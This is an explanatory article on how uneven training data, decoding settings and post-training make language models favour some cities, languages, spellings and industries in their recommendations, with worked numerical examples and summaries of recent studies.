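# Training-data bias in the recommendations of language models, and whether a model can audit itself

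## What makes training data skewed and a recommendation biased

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People first used them mainly to draft text and answer questions, but now also ask them for advice about which restaurant to book, what to study, where to put their savings and which city to found a company in. The models base this advice on patterns in their training text, which covers some places, industries, firms and opinions far more than others. Training-data bias in recommendations is a tendency to favor some options over others because of this uneven coverage.

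Researchers can measure the unevenness of the training text fairly well by counting. Deciding what an unbiased recommendation would look like is harder, and much of the disagreement over whether a model is biased is about this question.

### From text to answer

Developers begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection called the training corpus. Given a passage up to some point, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model has learned grammar, a great many facts, and which names tend to appear in which settings. Pretraining rewards only accurate prediction of text. If articles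 about start-ups keep naming the same few cities, it rewards giving those cities a high probability, whether the writers named them because they suit founders or because the writers live there.

A pretrained model continues text, and post-training teaches it to answer questions as an assistant would. Developers first tune the model on example instructions with good responses. People or other models then compare candidate answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind they preferred. Many developers add a further round on worked problems in mathematics and programming. Human judgment directly shapes post-training. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that the annotators' judgments become the "human preferences" that guide the tuning, and that clients and project managers often choose which values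 the annotators apply.

To answer a user's question, the trained model computes probabilities for the first token of the answer. The software draws one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, and higher settings make it more likely to take less probable ones. The same question can therefore produce different answers, so a single answer is poor evidence of the model's tendencies. Many products also run a web search first and give the model the results, in which case the recommendation depends on the search engine as well as on the training.

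### What large corpora contain

The companies behind the leading commercial models do not disclose exactly what they train on. San Martín and Trekker (2026) note in *Introducing Human-Centeredness in AI-Assisted Lexicography* that most observers believe Common Crawl is the largest component. Common Crawl is a nonprofit that copies web pages and gives the copies away; its archive for October 2026 holds 2.16 billion pages. Developers filter this material and mix it with other sources, such as books and code, so its make-up is only a proxy for the corpus of any particular model, though it is the best public one.

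English dominates the training data. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of how well models command thirty languages, puts English at 41.06% of Common Crawl, an archive of web text, followed by German at 5.98%, Japanese at 5.72%, Chinese at 4.99% and Spanish at 4.66%. Arabic has some 370 million speakers and 0.65% of the archive, while German has 135 million speakers and about 25 times as much text per speaker. Fijian and Dzongkha (the national language of Bhutan) have the lowest shares, at roughly 0.0001% each. In the same test, models translated better in languages with larger shares. Translation quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share, where 1 would be a perfect straight line.

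*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, another 2026 paper, compares each language's share of pages with its share of the world's speakers. The last column below divides the share of pages by the share of speakers, so a value above 1 means the language has a larger share of pages than of speakers.

| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages | Share of the world's speakers | Ratio |
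|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.28 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.65 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.39 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.17 |

English's measured share of the web depends on whether one counts pages or sites. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) reports 45.14% of pages, based on the language tags on Common Crawl's extracted text. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* reports 49.5% of sites for August 2026. In every count, the next most common language has a far smaller share.

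The location of a page's source is harder to determine than its language. Common Crawl's statistics sort pages by the ending of the web address. In 2026, European endings account for 29.70% of pages, Asian endings for 8.89%, South American for 2.97% and African for 0.61%. Another 44.95% of pages use .com or .net, which belong to no region. The 1.59% listed for North America therefore doesn't measure how much American text the archive holds, because so many American sites use .com.

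Training data is uneven for several reasons. *Corpus of Global Language Use*, a project that sorts web text by region, explains that a region's word count depends not only on its population but also on how many of its sites Common Crawl indexes, people's access to the internet, and the project's own cleaning decisions. Language choice also matters. Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers, but Burkert and colleagues observe that the Philippine internet is largely in English, so models probably see less Tagalog than the number of speakers suggests. The people who write online also don't represent the public politically. Common Crawl has acknowledged that its data "has always been biased towards English content" and has started projects to widen its coverage.

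Developers then discard part of the crawl using quality filters, programs that score each page and drop the ones that fall short. Somebody has to define quality, and Ziems and colleagues give the definition of these filters as an example of how developers' own values can enter a system without anyone stating them. Curated collections lean further towards English than the raw web does. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* found that English makes up 57% of the volume of text data on Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing datasets, against 42% of Common Crawl pages. Multilingual sets that include English make up another 30% of the Hugging Face volume. This comparison does not isolate the effect of filtering, because people upload datasets for many purposes.

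For recommendations, names matter at least as much as languages. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted country names in the corpus of OLMo-2, a family of models whose developers publish their training text. The count covers 215 countries and territories and merges variants such as "U.S.A." and "United States". A named thing's exposure is the number of times it occurs in a corpus. China appears 441 million times, France 211.5 million, Brazil 67.3 million and Luxembourg 6.8 million. Brazil has about a third as many mentions as France, although its population is about three times as large. The counts follow a long-tailed, or Zipfian, distribution, in which a few names are extremely common and most are rare. In the textbook version of Zipf's law, the tenth most common item appears about a tenth as often as the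 most common one.

The smaller datasets that researchers publish for particular language tasks are similarly uneven. *AtlasNLP* (2026), a catalogue of such datasets by country, found none attributed to 39 of 197 countries, and ten or fewer for 121. Only 18.2% of the records name a country explicitly, though, so a country with no entries may still have datasets that weren't labelled with its name.

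Post-training data can also contain much less cultural content than pretraining data. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million samples from public datasets for cultural content, which includes food, holidays, social norms and values. About 65% of the pretraining samples had some, compared with 12% in a dataset for instruction tuning, 18% in a dataset of rated answers, and under 1% in a dataset for training models to reason. Mathematics and code account for much of the drop. The 65% figure does not describe the web as a whole, because the sample included 100,000 documents in English and 10,000 in each other language, which gave small languages more weight than they have online. Human annotators also agreed only modestly about what counts as cultural, but these problems are too small to explain a fall from 65% to under 1%. The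 fall is not inevitable, since 68% of the samples in Aya, an instruction dataset that a large multilingual community of volunteers wrote, have cultural content.

### Measured against what

None of these counts is enough to show a bias. China appears in the OLMo-2 corpus about 65 times as often as Luxembourg, but it has some 2,000 times as many people, so Luxembourg gets around thirty times the coverage per inhabitant. Whether Luxembourg has too little coverage or far too much depends on whether countries or people should be weighted equally, a choice that more counting cannot settle.

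Most definitions of bias in the literature build in this dependence. Danks and London (2017) complained in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* that debates had mixed descriptive and pejorative uses of the word, and they adopted the older, neutral sense of "deviation from a standard". The standard may be statistical, such as a true population value, or it may be moral or legal. According to a review of his book *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Thomas Kelly similarly treats bias as a systematic, non-random departure from a norm or a standard of correctness. A biased coin departs from the standard that fair coins set and a biased referee departs from a norm of impartiality, but people blame only the referee. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing a non-pejorative sense of the word.

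The neutral sense of "bias" is the workable one for measuring models. In this sense, a model is biased if its answers systematically depart from a stated reference standard, meaning an outside figure or rule that defines unbiased answers. Measuring bias takes many answers, to distinguish a systematic departure from an accident of sampling. The standard must be stated because whether a given set of answers is biased depends on which standard is used.

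Suppose one city really is the best place in a country to found a company, and a model names it every time anyone asks.

The easiest standard to apply is that a model should name each option as often as it occurs in the world. If the city hosts 12% of new firms, an unbiased model names it 12% of the time, and a model that always names it overshoots by a factor of more than eight. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) applies this standard to datasets of captioned pictures. It compares how often each country appears for a given kind of thing with the real-world distribution of that thing, and uses a factor of 1.5 as the threshold for a mismatch. On average, 33.8% of countries were under-represented and 32.4% over-represented. The standard is sensible for a collection that ought to depict the world, but odd for advice. If the city is the best choice, a model that met the standard would send 88%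 of founders elsewhere to match where founders already go, and people who ask for a recommendation generally hope to do better than that. The standard is easier to defend when nobody knows which city is best, because founders stake their own money on the choice and their decisions carry some information.

Measured merit is a better standard for this question. By this standard, an unbiased model names the option that scores highest on a stated outcome, such as the share of firms that survive five years. The model should then always name the best city, and regularly naming another would be a bias. But merit is hard to measure, because evidence of it is most plentiful where coverage is most plentiful, and a score such as reputation may measure little more than coverage.

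A recommendation can depend on how visible something is online rather than how good it is. Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, listed all 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in two markets in Bali and put 96 questions to four AI systems that search the web before answering. The odds that a venue would appear in the answers were 1.92 times as high if it had its own website, and they also rose with the number of reviews it had and with mentions elsewhere on the web. Star rating made no detectable difference to whether a venue appeared, though it did help determine which of the recommended venues came first. Star ratings are a rough measure of quality, and search results shaped these answers along with training, but if the systems chose venues on merit, one would expect ratings to have some detectable effect on which venues appeared.

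A rule of equal prominence, which research on rankings usually calls equal exposure, requires that every eligible option be recommended equally often. Under that rule, always naming one city is the most biased a set of answers can be. The rule looks absurd if that city is far better than its rivals, but quite reasonable if a dozen cities are about equally good. In the second case, a model that always names the same city gives it all the benefit of being recommended because of a tiny or imaginary lead. Whether the rule makes sense therefore depends on the size of the gap between the options, which a ranking alone does not show.

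A recommendation can also be judged by how well it fits the user. The best city for a software founder with investors lined up may be a poor one for someone who needs a laboratory or low rent, or who has to stay near a sick parent. A city can be best on average and still be wrong for most of the people who ask. By this standard, a model that recommends the same city to everyone is biased unless that city is best for each of them. Tailoring is also risky, because a model may fit its answer to a stereotype of the user instead of what the user has told it.

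Always recommending the same city can therefore be unbiased under four fairly narrow conditions: the user wanted a single best place; the city ranks first on evidence that doesn't depend on its fame; its lead is larger than the measurement error; and it still ranks first for this particular user. If any of these conditions fails, the charge of bias has some basis. Even when they all hold, advice that is right for each founder can have bad results overall. If very many founders follow the same recommendation, rents and wages in the city rise, and a merit score based on past arrivals doesn't account for that.

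### Prominence, fault and missing options

Often there is no defensible standard for how often a model should recommend an option. In that case the right word is prominence, which means how often and how high the option appears in recommendations, without any claim that this is too much. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) put 100 questions about investing, studying, careers and start-ups to eleven models and asked for ranked lists of five. Artificial intelligence appeared in about 75% of the lists. They decline to call this a bias because "no authoritative list specifies how often AI should appear". To test for bias, they used questions with checkable answers, such as what a particular job pays, and compared the models' estimates with US government records. The records provide a standard for judging whether an estimate is too high, which the recommendations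 lacked.

An established bias may still be harmless, or even welcome. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses the word descriptively, for a systematic shift in a model's decisions caused by the presence or absence of some attribute in the input. The paper separates this from normative bias, meaning unfairness or discrimination, and holds that whether a given factor is inappropriate depends on the task. The descriptive definition uses as its reference standard a decision that stays the same when only that attribute changes. Suppose a model steers families away from cities with high murder rates. Its advice changes with the murder rate, so it is biased in the descriptive sense, but hardly anyone would want that bias removed. Most people would object if the advice changed with the ethnic make-up of the city, all else equal. The same experiment could produce both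 findings with the same effect size, so judging one acceptable and the other unfair requires a moral or legal premise.

A model can fail to recommend an option for different reasons, which need different remedies. In a failure of knowledge, training left the model with too little information about the option to name it, as is likely for a small town with a few dozen mentions in the corpus. In a failure of selection, the model has the option in front of it and still passes over it. A tester can distinguish the two by including a list of real options in the question and asking the model to choose from it. If the model now chooses the neglected option at a fair rate, the problem was a lack of knowledge. If it still never chooses the option, the cause lies in how it selects. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (Chen, Weng and Moro, 2026) reports a failure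 of selection in a restaurant audit, where models given lists of real venues never recommended 41.5% of them. A search tool or a good database can supply missing knowledge, but will do little for an option that the model passes over even when it has the facts.

This test has limits. A model that must pick ten options from a hundred has to pass over ninety, and if those ninety are worse, it hasn't failed. Identifying a failure of selection therefore requires a reference standard, as identifying any other bias does. A list of names also leaves the model with unequal information, since it has many associations from training with a famous name but may know nothing about an obscure option beyond its name. Part of what looks like a failure of selection may then be a lack of knowledge, which a list of names can't fix. Giving the model the same facts about every option helps separate the two.

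### An invented example in numbers

The figures that follow are made up. A city hosts 12% of a country's new firms. In a training corpus it receives 30% of all mentions of start-up cities. When users ask a model trained on that corpus where to found a company, 55% of the recommendations name the city. With share in the world as the reference standard, three ratios describe the situation:

- data skew, the corpus share over the share in the world: 30 ÷ 12 = 2.5
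- amplification, the share of recommendations over the corpus share: 55 ÷ 30 = 1.83
- total bias, the share of recommendations over the share in the world: 55 ÷ 12 = 4.58

The total is the product of the other two, because the corpus share cancels out: (30 ÷ 12) × (55 ÷ 30) = 55 ÷ 12. The city gets about four and a half times as many recommendations as its share of new firms would warrant. The other cities together have 88% of the new firms and get 45% of the recommendations, about half of what this standard would give them.

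Splitting the total shows what each repair could achieve. If developers removed the amplification and left the corpus alone, the city would still receive 30% of recommendations, two and a half times its share of firms. If they instead rebalanced the corpus so that the city had 12% of mentions, and amplification stayed at 1.83, it would receive 22%. But amplification might change, since the figure describes one situation and is not a constant of the model. It is also limited by an option's share of mentions. An option with 60% of mentions cannot have an amplification above 1.67, because it cannot receive more than 100% of recommendations. The ratios also do not establish why the model favours the city. Some of the mentions may be complaints about the rent, and the cause may be something in post-training that has little to do with how often the name occurs.

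Suppose instead that the better standard for advice is the city's share of the country's firms that survive five years, and that this share is 20% because firms there last longer than elsewhere. Data skew falls to 1.5 and the total to 2.75. Amplification is still 1.83, because it compares the answers with the corpus and uses no outside figure. People who disagree about how often a model should recommend the city can therefore still agree on how much the model exaggerates the city's share of its training text. But they need the corpus to calculate this, and for most commercial models only the developer has it. An outsider can compare the 55% in the answers with the 12% or 20% standard, but cannot directly observe the 30% in the corpus.

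## How frequency in the data becomes preference in the answer

In the invented example, the city had 30% of the mentions in the corpus and 55% of the recommendations. Two things could explain the increase. The city may have a larger share of the passages that recommend a place than of those that only mention one, so the model would be reproducing a skew that does not show up in a simple count of names. Or the steps after pretraining may enlarge the lead that the city has in the corpus.

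### Prediction copies the proportions of the text

Take three cities, again with made-up figures. Suppose that the sentences in a corpus that recommend a place to found a company name city A in 50% of cases, B in 30% and C in 20%. When the model reaches the point where the name belongs, it assigns the cities probabilities qA, qB and qC. Its training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the city that actually follows. The average loss over all these sentences is

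−(0.5 ln qA + 0.3 ln qB + 0.2 ln qC)

which is smallest when the three probabilities equal the three shares. The loss is then about 1.03. A model that put 0.9 on A and 0.05 on each of the others would do worse, at 1.55, because half the sentences name a city to which it gave almost no probability. Pretraining therefore pushes a model towards the proportions in the text and not beyond them. Software that drew answers in those proportions would recommend A half the time.

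Corpora seldom contain the same sentence thousands of times, so a model has to generalize from passages that only resemble the question. The names that appear alongside a name then matter more than its total count. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, showed this for facts. For 25 kinds of factual relation, such as a country and its capital, they counted how often the two names occur together in the training text of three open models. They then tested how cleanly each model links the two internally by editing its representation of the first name and seeing whether the model gave a different answer of the same kind. In the OLMo models, the quality of the link correlated at 0.82 with how often the two names occur together, compared with 0.66 and 0.59 for the counts of each name alone. Clean links formed consistently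 once pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times in the training text of a model with 7 billion parameters, and about 4,000 times for one with 1 billion.

Frequency also predicts whether a model gets a fact right. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, asked OLMo-7B about 1,197 facts in twelve languages. The probability of a correct answer had a correlation of 0.93 with the logarithm of the fact's frequency, and the relationship was already strong early in pretraining. But when they predicted recall from frequency alone, using the best cut-off for each language, they were right for 84% of facts in Greek and only 60% in Spanish. Some predictions were wrong partly because the model carried knowledge over from English into languages where the fact was rare.

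Both experiments concern facts. A city that often appears next to "best" or "leading" presumably becomes more likely to be recommended in the same way, but neither experiment tested this, and Merullo and colleagues deliberately excluded looser associations, such as the one between pilots and men.

### Exposure and judged popularity in OLMo

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, study something closer to preference. They indexed the complete 7.4-trillion-token training corpus of the OLMo 3 models. From Wikidata, a public database of named things, they drew 5,000 random entities for each of five types: people, places, organizations, works of art and products. They counted how often each entity occurs under any of its names, after using another model to remove ambiguous names such as "us" for the United States.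 For each type they kept the 200 entities with the lowest counts and the 200 with the highest, 2,000 in all.

They then asked two OLMo models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, how popular these entities are. In one version, the model scored each entity from 0 to 1,000, and they averaged three attempts. In the other, they gave the model two entities, asked three times which was more popular, and took the majority answer. They turned these pairwise results into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method. As an outside measure of popularity, they used Wikipedia page views from July 2015 to the end of 2024. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with exposure, averaged over the five types. A correlation of 1 would mean an identical order.

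| Measure of popularity | All entities | 200 rarest of each type | 200 most frequent of each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| 32B model, pairwise choices | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |
| 32B model, direct scores | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| 7B model, pairwise choices | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| 7B model, direct scores | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |

The larger model's pairwise judgments correlate slightly more strongly with exposure, measured by corpus counts, than Wikipedia page views do. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the judgments align more with exposure than with Wikipedia, but that conclusion also requires the correlation between the judgments and the page views, which they don't report.

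The figures in the first column look stronger than they are because the sample comes from the two ends of the scale. A measure that separated the rare group from the frequent group but ordered the entities within each group at random would already score 0.75. The other two columns, which show correlations within each group, are a better guide. There, the larger model's pairwise choices correlate weakly to moderately with exposure. This correlation is still higher than the one between page views and exposure. It is also higher than the smaller model's, so scale did not weaken the link to exposure.

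The study is correlational, and fame in the world produces text, page views and perhaps the opinions of the people who rated answers in post-training, which both models had been through. The study also tests judgments of popularity, not recommendations. A model can correctly judge that a fast-food chain is better known than a family restaurant and still recommend the restaurant. Relying on exposure may even be a sensible way to answer a question about popularity correctly.

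### How decoding and reward training sharpen a lead

Software has to pick an answer from the probabilities. The temperature setting, T, controls how random the pick is by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10.

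| Setting | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 (the model's own probabilities) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Temperature 0.5 (power 2) | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 |
| Temperature 0.25 (power 4) | 0.866 | 0.112 | 0.022 |
| Temperature 0 (always the top option) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the temperature widens the leading city's existing lead but never changes the order of the cities. At zero, a city with 34% of the probability would get every recommendation, even if two others had 33% each. Software applies temperature to one token at a time, so the figures are approximate for names several tokens long.

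Post-training can have the same effect at any temperature. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace it to what they call typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer text that is familiar and predictable. Their argument starts from the usual recipe for reward training. Developers fit a reward function r(y) to the raters' choices, so that answers people like score highly. They then look for new answer probabilities π(y) that maximize

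average reward − β × (distance from the base model)

The base model here is the model before reward training, with probabilities p(y). The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(π(y)/p(y)) over the new model's answers and equals zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets how heavily a departure counts. This problem has a known exact solution:

π(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

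where ∝ means "proportional to". Now suppose that raters reward two things, the real merit of an answer, u(y), and its familiarity, for which the base model's own log-probability is a stand-in. Then r(y) = u(y) + α ln p(y), where α measures how much raters care about familiarity. Substituting this into the solution turns exp((α/β) ln p(y)) into p(y) raised to the power α/β, and the result is

π(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β)

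If several answers have equal merit, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels, so each answer's probability is proportional to its base probability raised to a power above 1. When α equals β, the power is 2 and the three cities have probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, the same as at temperature 0.5. When α is three times β, the power is 4 and city A gets 87% of the recommendations.

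For city C to be as likely to be recommended as city A, its merit must exceed A's by (α + β) × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92 × (α + β). Without typicality bias, the required lead would be about 0.92 × β. If α equals β, the raters' bias therefore doubles the lead the less familiar city needs. A large enough lead in merit can still overcome familiarity, so the bias does the most harm when the options are close in merit.

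The evidence that α is positive comes from HelpSteer, a public set of rated answers. *Verbalized Sampling* uses 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that raters had judged equally correct, and tests whether the answer more probable under a base model was rated more helpful. It estimates α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer whose log-probability was one standard deviation higher had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher rating. These estimates of α can't be used directly in the formula, because they use the average log-probability per token while the derivation uses that of the whole answer. The ratings also cover the helpfulness of entire answers, so this test doesn't show whether raters mark an answer up for naming a company they have heard of.

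Finished models draw on a narrow range of answers. Asked a hundred times to name a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet said California 95 times. Across 40 such questions, each with at least twenty valid answers, a hundred direct requests produced on average only 10% of the valid answers. Asking for a list of twenty at a time raised this to 64%, and asking for a probability beside each item, the technique the paper is named after, raised it to 67%. The model can evidently still produce the other answers, and a user who asks for twenty options will see far more of them than one who asks for the best. In the question about states, the probabilities the model gave were also closer than its direct answers to how often each state appears in RedPajama, a large public corpus used as a stand-in for the undisclosed training data.

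Asking a model to spread its answers evenly can fail. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models told to choose evenly among options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. On some questions, the most likely option led the next by over 14 units of log-probability, or odds of more than a million to one. Raising the temperature to 2 would still leave odds above a thousand to one.

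However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some combinations of model and dataset give answers that are more varied than the target rather than narrower.

### American English from corpus to answer

Frequency and merit are hard to separate for cities or companies, since good ones attract attention. Spelling is a cleaner test because "color" is no better than "colour", so if models favor one, frequency is the likely cause. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) followed 1,813 matched pairs of American and British forms through each stage of model development in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*.

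American forms are more common in all six pretraining corpora the study examined. In C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl, American spellings make up 75% of the occurrences and American vocabulary, such as "elevator" for "lift", 67%. Across the 21 public post-training datasets, the American share is 76% overall, ranging from 65% in one set of instructions to 90% in another. When the datasets are grouped by purpose, those that teach models which answers are safer have the highest share, at 87%.

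The next stage is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before a model processes it. Developers build it from text too, and strings that are common in that text tend to get short encodings. Eight of the nine tokenizers needed more tokens for British spellings, by about 3% to 5%, and all nine needed more for British vocabulary, by 13% to 19%. Developers who adopt an existing tokenizer can also inherit its skew. StableLM-2 comes from a British company, but its tokenizer splits all the tested words exactly as GPT-4's does.

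Nayeem and Rafiei tested what the models themselves had learned by comparing the probabilities they gave to pairs of sentences that differ only in the regional form and have the same number of tokens. All ten models gave the British version a lower probability. The ten were five base models and their post-trained versions, and the gap was larger in the post-trained version of all five. They note that this pattern does not establish that post-training caused the increase, and that doing so would take a controlled intervention.

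Finally, they asked ten models everyday and encyclopedic questions and classified the answers by variety of English, using a method that had been 93% accurate on news articles. When the prompt didn't specify a variety, the method classified between 66% and 79% of answers as American. Asking for British English reduced the American share much more in some models than in others. On encyclopedic questions, it fell from 79% to 45% for GPT-4o but only from 74% to 70% for StableLM-2.

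By the same classification, the six pretraining corpora are between 72% and 80% American. The answers are about as American as the corpora, with little sign of amplification, even though the probability gap widened during post-training. The comparison is rough because these are not the exact corpora of the models tested. Still, it suggests that not every kind of choice collapses onto one option, as the choice of a state or city does. A model answers a question such as "name a state" with a single choice of word, whereas the variety of English in an answer results from many small choices, each with its own context.

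### Is post-training the main cause?

Sharpening raises probabilities to a power, which widens an existing lead but cannot create one, so on this account post-training is a secondary cause of the model's preferences. There is also a case that it is the main cause.

The best evidence for that case comes from words that are rare in ordinary text but common in model output. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and post-trained versions of a small Llama model continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts. The post-trained version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, against 0.6 for the base model. Of the 814 words that the post-trained version used significantly more than the base model did, 813 were also more common in its output than in the abstracts' real second halves. High frequency in the training corpus cannot explain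 the post-trained version's use of "nuanced", because the base model learned from that corpus and hardly used the word.

Juzek and Ward then tested whether human raters could be responsible. They recruited 400 people from countries in Africa and Southeast Asia, where technology companies often hire such raters, and showed them pairs of abstracts of equal length and similar content. One abstract in each pair had many of the suspect words and the other had few. After careless participants were excluded, the remaining participants preferred the version with more of these words in 52.4% of 4,039 comparisons. This preference is small, but training on enormous numbers of comparisons could turn it into a large change in the model. The result does not rule out other parts of post-training as a cause, such as the example answers the Llama model also learned from.

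Those example answers matter a good deal. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much the answers of Olmo 3 models vary at each stage of post-training, using sixteen answers to every prompt on fifteen tasks. Two versions were trained on different data but went through the same three stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Another group of models skipped the first two stages. The table shows the change in diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

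| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preferences | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (examples from two other models) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (examples from many sources) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss in the Think version came before any preference data was used, so typicality bias among raters can't be the whole explanation. Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to predict the next word, so the model keeps copying the proportions of its text, but that text now comes from two other models and is much less varied than the web. The Instruct version lost less at this stage, even though its developers built it on the already narrowed Think model.

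Some of this loss is welcome. On a coding test, only 38% of the lost variety was among correct answers, and the rest was among wrong ones. On a test of following instructions, 83% was among correct answers. An adviser that stops recommending bad options also becomes less varied, so a drop in diversity alone does not prove that the advice has got worse.

To isolate the effect of pretraining, researchers could train the same model twice, on corpora that differ only in how often they mention some option, and then give both copies the same post-training. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, considered a version of this but rejected it as too expensive. They swapped the fine-tuning data instead. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds for every combination.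 They scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number in the question pulls the answer towards it. The scores grouped more closely by pretrained model than by instruction data, which suggests that pretraining was the larger source of these biases. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned on two shared datasets showed the same pattern.

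This is good evidence against the view that fine-tuning data alone determines a model's biases. It is weaker evidence about the pretraining corpus, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design. The experiment did not include training on preferences between answers, the stage that Juzek and Ward blame. Fine-tuning had a larger effect than one would expect from the main result. On one test, which measures whether prior beliefs sway the judgment of a valid argument, both base models scored close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1. Fine-tuning each model on its own data moved the scores in opposite directions, to 0.50 for T5 and −0.32 for OLMo.

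So the two positions conflict less than they seem to. For a choice among well-known names, the most likely explanation is that pretraining determines which option is ahead and post-training determines by how much. The overuse of "nuanced" needs a different explanation, in which post-training adds a new preference. Anyone with access to both the base model and the finished model can check which explanation fits recommendations by comparing how the two rank the options. The order should stay the same if post-training only strengthens existing preferences and change if it adds new ones.

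### When the answers return to the corpus

Models' answers end up on web pages that are later used as training data. If a model exaggerates the lead of the option that appears most often in its data, and its successor trains on those answers, the lead may grow with each generation.

How far the skew grows depends on how much of the new text is machine-written. The three-city example shows this if we assume that each generation of models squares the proportions in its corpus. If each new corpus consisted entirely of the previous model's answers, city A's share of recommendations would go from 66% to 87% to 98% in three generations. If instead 80% of each corpus came from people who kept naming the cities in the original proportions, and 20% from the latest model, the human text would limit the growth, and A's share would rise from 66% to 71% and then level off at about 73%. These are toy calculations,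 but they show why the same feedback can be ruinous or fairly mild.

Simulations support this and suggest that selecting which outputs to keep adds another danger. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) repeatedly fitted simple statistical distributions to their own output, in some runs keeping only the samples that a biased filter approved. In one test, the data had a large cluster and a small one. When filtered output replaced the old data, the small cluster disappeared in two of three settings and nearly disappeared in the third. When filtered output was added to the old data, the small cluster shrank but survived. In a second test, adding unfiltered output left the spread of the data close to its starting value, but adding filtered output reduced it from about 2.0 to 0.24. Developers of language models filter both their data and the machine-written examples they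 use in post-training, so the filtered case is the relevant one. Language is far more complex than these distributions, so it is unknown whether real corpora lose minority options at a similar rate.

Model outputs can also change what humans write. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) raises the concern that people who keep reading similar outputs will come to think more alike. Recommendations have a more direct effect. If founders follow a model's advice to move to city A, journalists will write about the companies they start there, and the next corpus will mention A more often even if it contains no machine-written text.

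## Industries, companies and brands that models favour

In the five-item lists of recommendations that Trabelsi and colleagues collected from eleven models, artificial intelligence (AI) appeared in nearly every answer about start-ups and fields of study, in 61% of answers about careers and in 41% of answers about investments. When AI appeared, its average position was 1.23, so the models usually put it first. The share of lists that included AI ranged from 57% to 86% depending on the model.

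The wording of the questions probably raised these figures, because every question asked for the top, best or most promising options at the moment. Trabelsi and colleagues cite an anonymous 2026 manuscript, *Where do LLMs learn to recommend AI?*, which found that superlatives and phrases such as "right now" make models recommend AI more often. The figures also measure only prominence. People who follow the business news might likewise name AI as the most promising field of the moment, but not suggest it to a friend who is choosing a career.

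### Checking estimates about AI against official records

To test whether models overrate AI jobs, Trabelsi and colleagues took 2,004 job records from US Department of Labor files, half of them with AI-related titles. They matched AI jobs with other jobs in the same year, occupation, state, industry and wage level, then asked the models to estimate each job's annual salary from its title, occupation, location and a few other details. On average, the models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and by 3.5% for the others. After adjustment for the matching, the gap was 7.5 percentage points. All eleven models favoured the AI jobs, by 4.6 to 18.9 points.

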